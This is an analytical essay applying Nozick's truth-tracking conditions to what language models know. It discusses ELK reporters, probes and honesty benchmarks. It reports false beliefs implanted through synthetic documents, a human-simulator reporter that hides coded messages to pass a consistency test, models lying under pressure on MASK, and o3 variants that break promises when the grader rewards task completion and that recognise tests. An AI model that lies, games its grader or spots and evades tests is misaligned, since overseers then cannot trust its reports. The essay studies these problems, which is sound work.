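The first is a long-settled fact. A model answers that the capital of France is Paris. If Lyon had been the capital for the past century, encyclopedias and newspapers would have said so, and the model would have answered "Lyon". If the government had moved to Lyon last week, a model with no access to the news would still answer "Paris". Nozick's condition is about the closest world in which Paris is not the capital, so the verdict depends on which change is smaller. Countries usually move their capitals only after years of plans and arguments, and the model would have trained on reports of these. The closest worlds therefore probably have different training text, and the model probably does track the fact. This verdict depends on backtracking, as Wallbridge's defence of the man at the rubbish chute did.

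A model's correct answers about facts that can change quickly may fail the sensitivity condition. Suppose that Reed was mayor of a town when a model's training ended in June, that she faced Cole in an election in September, and that in December the model names Reed as mayor. If Cole won, the answer is false and the other conditions do not matter. If Reed won by a few hundred votes, the answer is correct. But in the closest world in which she is not mayor, those votes went to Cole, and the model would still name Reed, so its answer is not sensitive. A test that counts correct answers would give the model full marks, so accuracy alone cannot settle whether a model knows. The model does track the fact that Reed was mayor in June, and if it gave that date along with her name, it would be stating something it knew.

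The third example is the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a computer check every step of a proof. Since a theorem could not have been false, the three readings make no difference here, and whether the model knows the theorem depends on adherence. The model is better placed than Bobby, whose grandmother was guessing, because textbooks state the theorem because it was proved. But if nobody had yet found a proof, the theorem would still be true and the model would probably call it an open problem. Nozick gives no way of deciding whether that world is near enough to count. A system that runs the proof checker itself at least avoids textbook mistakes.

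Changing the prompt does not change any of these three facts. If a user writes that France has moved its capital and the model agrees, Paris is still the capital, and the model's agreement shows how much weight it gives to a user's word. Changing the prompt is a good test only when the fact is about the prompt itself, such as the number of mugs in a photograph the user supplies. A researcher can then change the photograph and see whether the answer changes too.

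### From the fact to the training text, and from the text to the model

For facts settled before training, a model can be sensitive only if what people wrote depends on the facts and what the model believes depends on what people wrote. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about the second dependence. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false statements, including that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The most successful technique was to write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the statement was true, and train the model on them together with ordinary web pages.

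The model then used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated what bakeries spend on maintenance. It mostly kept its implanted beliefs when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false, and when another model argued with it for four rounds. In a related experiment, longer reasoning did not reliably correct a different model's false belief. The technique worked less well for statements that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

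These results suggest that a model would believe a plausible statement that its training documents consistently make, even if the statement were false. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that whoever controls the training data can "play the role of a Cartesian demon". Apart from being inaccurate, the beliefs also largely meet their requirements for belief, so something can be a belief in nearly every respect and still be insensitive to the facts.

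Nozick's man in the tank is a closer comparison, because his operators make him believe something true. Slocum and colleagues also implanted twenty true statements, alongside twenty false ones, in a smaller model. If the researchers could just as easily have implanted the opposite of one of the true statements, the model would have believed that instead, so its belief fails the adherence condition, as the man's does. Most training is different, because nobody decides in advance what all the documents will say about Paris. The experiment cannot show whether ordinary writing depends on the facts, because the researchers changed only the documents, not the facts.

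*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) deals in part with that other dependence, of writing on fact. People who measure, look things up and argue with one another correct many errors, and their corrections shape what they write. If the effects survive in a model after training, its outputs have what Reynolds calls derivative answerability, meaning that they depend partly on corrections that other people made in response to the facts. Writers of propaganda also revise their work, but to suit the audience or the party, so a model trained on propaganda learns from corrections that had little to do with the truth.

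A model inherits no further correction after its training ends. Later changes in the world can affect its answers only through what Reynolds calls a live route, such as a search engine, a measuring instrument or a person who checks the output. He therefore assesses the whole arrangement of model, tools and reviewers. A model might write that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead because such figures are common in laboratory reports, or because a calibrated instrument has just measured that amount. A different amount of lead in the sample would have changed the figure only in the second case.

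An arrangement that includes a tool can correct itself only if information about the fact reaches it and it can detect a discrepancy. The check must not simply repeat the original error, the discrepancy must be specific enough to act on, and something must then change as a result. A search engine with an out-of-date index fails the first of these conditions, and a thermometer whose fault alarm everyone ignores fails the last.

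In the mayor example, a system that searches today's news would name Cole if Cole had won, so it meets the sensitivity condition, which the model alone does not. If the search returned only pages from June, the system would fail the condition too. Searching and recalling are different methods in Nozick's sense, so the same product could know who the mayor is when it searches but not when it answers from memory. Deciding how finely to divide methods further raises the generality problem again.

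Reynolds calls his subject "truth-tracking" but explicitly separates it from Nozick's. He means the support that an arrangement has for getting things right over a range of tasks, while Nozick's conditions apply to one belief at a time. Reynolds also proposes tests but reports none on real systems. One test would give a system a search tool and a measuring tool for two sets of medical questions, one answerable from guidelines and the other only from the state of a particular patient. Searching should help mainly with the first set and measuring mainly with the second. If searching helped equally with both, this would count against his account. A model without outside information cannot register what happened after its training, and no experiment is needed to show this. Whether Reynolds's finer distinctions predict which tools will help is still unknown.

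### Right answers that could have been wrong

Adherence is easier to test than sensitivity, because a researcher can keep the fact fixed and ask about it again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and closely related questions.

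Randomly scattered errors would produce a fall of about this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets all four of four independent questions right about 89% of the time. The best models also got every family right at least once in four tries. It seems that a correct answer to almost any of these questions could have been wrong, though rarely. Nozick does not say how rare such errors must be. With a threshold of 0.95, a belief that the model would form 97% of the time when it was true would meet Roush's version of the condition. However, the average hides differences between questions. Since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, adherence is probably weaker for beliefs about what is in a picture than for beliefs about what is in a text.

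*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by nearly 20 points in law and in ethics. It also found signs that 13.8% of the questions had leaked into training data. Nozick's theory allows memorised answers to count as knowledge, and most people know capital cities that way. But on average at least 7% of the questions went from right to wrong when only the form changed, and those correct answers fail the adherence condition unless we describe the method so narrowly that it covers only the original wording. Neither experiment on consistency can establish sensitivity to facts about the outside world, because neither changes such a fact.

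The challenges that Dies and colleagues put to models in conversation are also relevant to adherence. A model that gives up a true belief because a user denies it is much like Harman's newspaper reader, who would have believed the denials.

A model can also be right by guessing. *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers so that a model scores better by declining when in doubt. The firm also calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the questions it fails to get right. This rate matters even for the best models, because Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, one of the most accurate, got 67% of the questions right and got wrong or declined the other third.

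Two models that each get 600 of 1,000 questions right can give very different numbers of wrong answers, depending on how often they guess. A model with a rate of 60% gives wrong answers to 240 of the other 400 questions, so 29% of all its answers are wrong. With a rate of 5%, it would give only 20 wrong answers, or about 3% of the total. We can't tell from the rate whether any particular correct answer tracks the truth, since the test does not change the facts or repeat the question. But a high rate is a reason to suspect that some correct answers don't, because a model that usually answers when it lacks the information will sometimes be right by luck, and its lucky answers count towards the 600.

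A low rate does not show that a model knows much, either. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for a model with only about a billion parameters. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero, but it would fail the adherence condition for every fact in the test.

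## Tracking in definitions of latent knowledge and honest AI

A model can have information that it uses but never states, which AI researchers call latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, asked how to train a model to state this knowledge. This has become the main problem for which AI researchers need an account of what a model knows.

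### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its central part is a predictor, which takes the camera's pictures so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video would look fine, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor must have worked out somewhere in its computation that the camera will stop showing the room. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering.

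An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People could train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers hard ones correctly. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers accordingly. The two agree whenever the person is right. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which makes the same mistake.

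Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge. They think they can do without one for now because, in their counterexamples, the predictor obviously knows something the reporter leaves out. They list some informal signs of knowledge, two of which resemble tracking. The first is that some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation is part of why the model performs well. The second is that the model's output on the occasion in question scores much better in the real world than it would have if the fact had been different. They do not treat the signs as necessary for knowledge, and they allow that a model might show all of them and still not know.

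### Demski's version of the conditions

In *ELK Thought Dump*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2022) thinks a solution might need a definition of knowledge after all, and proposes Nozick's. He quotes the four conditions without the reference to method, then changes them considerably.

He first changes the meaning of "would". Suppose the predictor has seen someone push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere. It surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if we held the last domino up, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it has only seen the push. Its belief therefore fails the sensitivity condition when we test it by intervening on the fact and leaving the past unchanged.

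Sosa's man at the rubbish chute and the believer in Demski's example both infer an effect from its cause, and their beliefs fail to track the truth because we imagine the effect going wrong after the cause has happened. Wallbridge's reply would work here too. If the last domino had stayed up, nobody would have pushed the first, and this reply is even more plausible for the dominoes than for the chute because Demski stipulates that nothing will interfere. Demski's example is an objection to reading Nozick's conditionals as interventions, which Nozick never said we should do.

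Demski replaces the conditionals with conditional probabilities. In cases where the last domino stays up, the predictor rarely expects it to fall, because in most of them nobody pushed the first domino, and the predictor would have seen this. Roush had made the same replacement, but her rules would probably hold the push fixed, and the predictor would then fail her test as it fails the intervention test. Demski has no such rule, so his version more readily counts predictions as knowledge.

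He then drops the first two conditions, because nobody can check independently whether the diamond is there, and finding out what the predictor believes is the problem he is trying to solve. He combines the sensitivity and adherence conditions into one requirement, a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's saying that it is so. He considers this necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter, and thinks merging the conditions loses nothing important. He warns, however, that the correlation may be high in training and low once the system is in use.

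A made-up example shows why the warning matters. Of 1,000 cases, the diamond is present in 900, visibly stolen in 90, and stolen behind a tampered camera in 10. A reporter that answers according to what the camera shows is right 990 times, or 99% of the time, and the correlation coefficient between its answers and the facts is 0.94. It answers "present" in every case where the diamond is there, but also in 10 of the 100 thefts. If people labelled all 1,000 cases from the video, this reporter would match every label, while a truthful one would match only 990.

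Now suppose that every theft is hidden. The reporter outputs "present" in 100% of thefts. It is still 90% accurate because the diamond is usually there, but its answers no longer vary, so they cannot correlate with anything. We should expect this once the system is running, because it rejects any plan whose forecast video shows a theft, so only hidden thefts get through. The reporter is then like Henry in the district full of fake barns, because it has not changed, but the nearest possibility in which the diamond is stolen is now a theft it cannot detect.

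The example also suggests that merging the conditions loses information. A second reporter might detect all 100 thefts but raise 10 false alarms. Its correlation coefficient would be 0.95, almost the same as the first reporter's, although the owner of a diamond would much prefer the second. Roush's two separate thresholds would distinguish them.

Demski admits he cannot say how to build a reporter that meets his standard. In principle, one would take a probability distribution over everything that might be the case, including the predictor's own computation, and calculate the probability that the diamond is gone, given what the predictor computed. But the distribution would have to cover worlds whose basic makeup is unlike anything people have imagined, and one would have to specify what counts as a diamond in each, which is already most of the translation problem. Computing over so many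 worlds also looks intractable. And a perfect reasoner would report consequences that the predictor had never worked out, when the aim is to learn only what the predictor knows.

As a fallback, he imagines people reasoning perfectly about the predictor's computation from their own assumptions. He calls this "a bit absurd", since it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can figure out. He defends it by saying that if some other reporter did better, people would have no argument that its answers tracked the truth, and could never rationally trust it. This brings back something like the justification that Nozick had left out, because the owner of the vault needs both a reporter that tracks the truth and a way to tell that it does.

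### Testing a reporter by changing the predictor

A separate proposal by Demski keeps interventions but applies them to the predictor's internal state. It won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest, which drew 197 proposals. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, the test begins with an ordinary case and a supposition, such as that the diamond has been stolen. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer "stolen", and the predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed part. The reporter, which is not told about the supposition, then answers further questions, and a person judges whether the answers fit together. A direct translator should give a coherent story about a theft. A simple human simulator, which relies only on the video, should have trouble doing so when the supposed theft leaves the video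 unchanged.

A more elaborate human simulator defeats the test. It uses one fixed part of the predictor's state to hold coded messages. When that part looks normal, the reporter outputs what a person would believe from the video. When something has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a message, such as "suppose the diamond has been stolen", and outputs what a person told this would believe. Altering that one part is a much smaller change than altering everything a theft would affect, so the search selects it, and all the later answers are consistent. Demski had described such a reporter himself. He noticed that it always uses the same part of the predictor's state, whatever the question, and wondered whether this could be used to detect it. The Alignment Research Center also doubted that the test could be applied in general, since a good reporter's answers might depend on parts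 of the predictor scattered in no fixed pattern.

Other contestants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state. If two cases produce the same video but the diamond is missing in one, a direct translator gives different answers, while a human simulator gives the same answer in both. But a reporter can also get this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal, but not according to where the diamond is.

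### What probes have found

Researchers can study a simpler version of the problem in real language models, using a probe to look for answers they already know in a model's activations. The usual score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Their best probe recovered 89% of the difference in score between contexts where the models answered truthfully and contexts where they did not.

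Later work found that probes depend heavily on a statement's form. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, reordered their words, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. The less a statement resembled ordinary training text, the worse the probes separated true from false. For one Llama model, scores on simple statements started at 0.96 or above and fell steadily. The researchers trained the probes on the altered statements too, which makes it less likely that the probes had merely learned the original wording. The model's answers to direct questions about whether a statement was true got worse even faster. This suggests that the weakness lies partly in the model, and that some of what looks like a belief about a fact is tied to particular sentences.

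A probe can learn the wrong thing for the same reason a reporter can. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model until it deceived rivals every time, then trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe scored 0.006. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so nothing in the training data determines which of them the probe detects. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from its own activations, and a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

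The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Still, the first probe is much like the reporter in the diamond case, because its training data also fit two interpretations. Jayabahu could tell the two interpretations apart because he had the right answers for the deceptive cases. The vault's owner would need the right answers about hidden thefts, and doesn't have them.

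Lies are harder still to detect when an honest answer would use the same words. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie from a model that does know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compared a model's activations on 60 questions it could answer with those on 60 that nobody could answer, adding the same denial after each question. The difference between the two averages gave a direction in the activations that should correspond to knowing. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in a fourth. Differences between the questions may explain some of the success, since a text classifier could tell the answerable from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. When the researchers set their detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, none caught even half of the lies in any model.

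Probes may do poorly partly because models have no single direction for truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a recent hypothesis that models represent truth along many directions, some general and others specific to a subject. Even a perfect probe for belief would only reveal what the model believes, so if the predictor were wrong about the diamond, the probe would reproduce the error.

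### The fact, the belief and the listener's approval

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues distinguished truthful systems, which avoid saying what is false, from honest ones, which avoid saying what they believe to be false. A sycophantic system says what its listener will approve of. A truthful system's answers vary with the facts, an honest system's with its beliefs, and a sycophantic system's with the listener's approval. The three usually give the same answer and differ only in unusual situations. In the table, the vault's owner is assumed to approve of any answer that matches the video.

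| Situation | Truthful answer | Honest answer | Approved answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera shows it | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture, and the predictor detects this | Stolen | Stolen | Present |
| A thief takes it in a way that fools the predictor too | Stolen | Present | Present |
| A camera fault, which the predictor detects, shows an empty pedestal | Present | Present | Stolen |

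In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model a factual question several times in a neutral way and counted a consistent answer as its belief. Then they gave it a reason to say something else, such as a request to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. They counted a lie if the model contradicted its belief. The ten models they list, all from early 2025 or before, lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of the newer models tested still fit this pattern, but that two are both highly accurate and much more honest than the pattern would suggest. It is a preview and leaves its figures for a later post.

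The benchmark assumes that a model reveals its belief when nobody is pressuring it. A human simulator would pass because it gives every neutral questioner the same answer, which is what a person would believe. The test is good at detecting models that change their answers, but it cannot detect a model that never reports its own beliefs.

Pressure can also come from training. Developers often use an automated grader to score a model's outputs, and the model may learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. When the grader rewards what they want, it is hard to tell which of the two the model is following. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and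 that the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so more training made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned about its grader.

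Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Nozick's test for tracking, because it varies something the models' behaviour might depend on, their belief about the grader, and checks whether their behaviour changes too. It does not measure flattery of users, and in some of the coding tasks the models sided with the grader against users. But it shows how a model could keep a perfect record of honesty as long as it believed that its grader rewarded honesty.

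### More than stating no falsehoods

A requirement to state no falsehoods concerns only what a system actually says. The reporter that copies the camera would meet it in 990 of the 1,000 cases, and in all of them if the sample happened to contain no hidden thefts. Tracking is stricter because its sensitivity condition excludes this reporter wherever hidden thefts are a real possibility, and its adherence condition excludes a system that avoids falsehoods by never answering.

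A tracking standard is much harder to check than whether a statement is false, which depends only on the facts of that case. Testing whether a statement tracks the truth requires cases where the fact is different but everything the listener can see is the same, so the listener cannot find the right answer by looking.

The owner could stage hidden thefts herself, since she would then know the truth. To be 95% confident that a reporter misses fewer than 1% of them, she would have to stage about 300 and see it report every one. In ordinary operation, where one case in a hundred is a hidden theft, she would need about 30,000 cases and an independent way of finding out what had happened in each. Staging needs fewer cases but covers only the tricks she can think of, while the system searches through plans that she cannot follow. A capable model may also recognise a staged theft as a test. Højmark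 and colleagues found models recognising tests when a prompt stated what the grader wanted, and one model chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward it.
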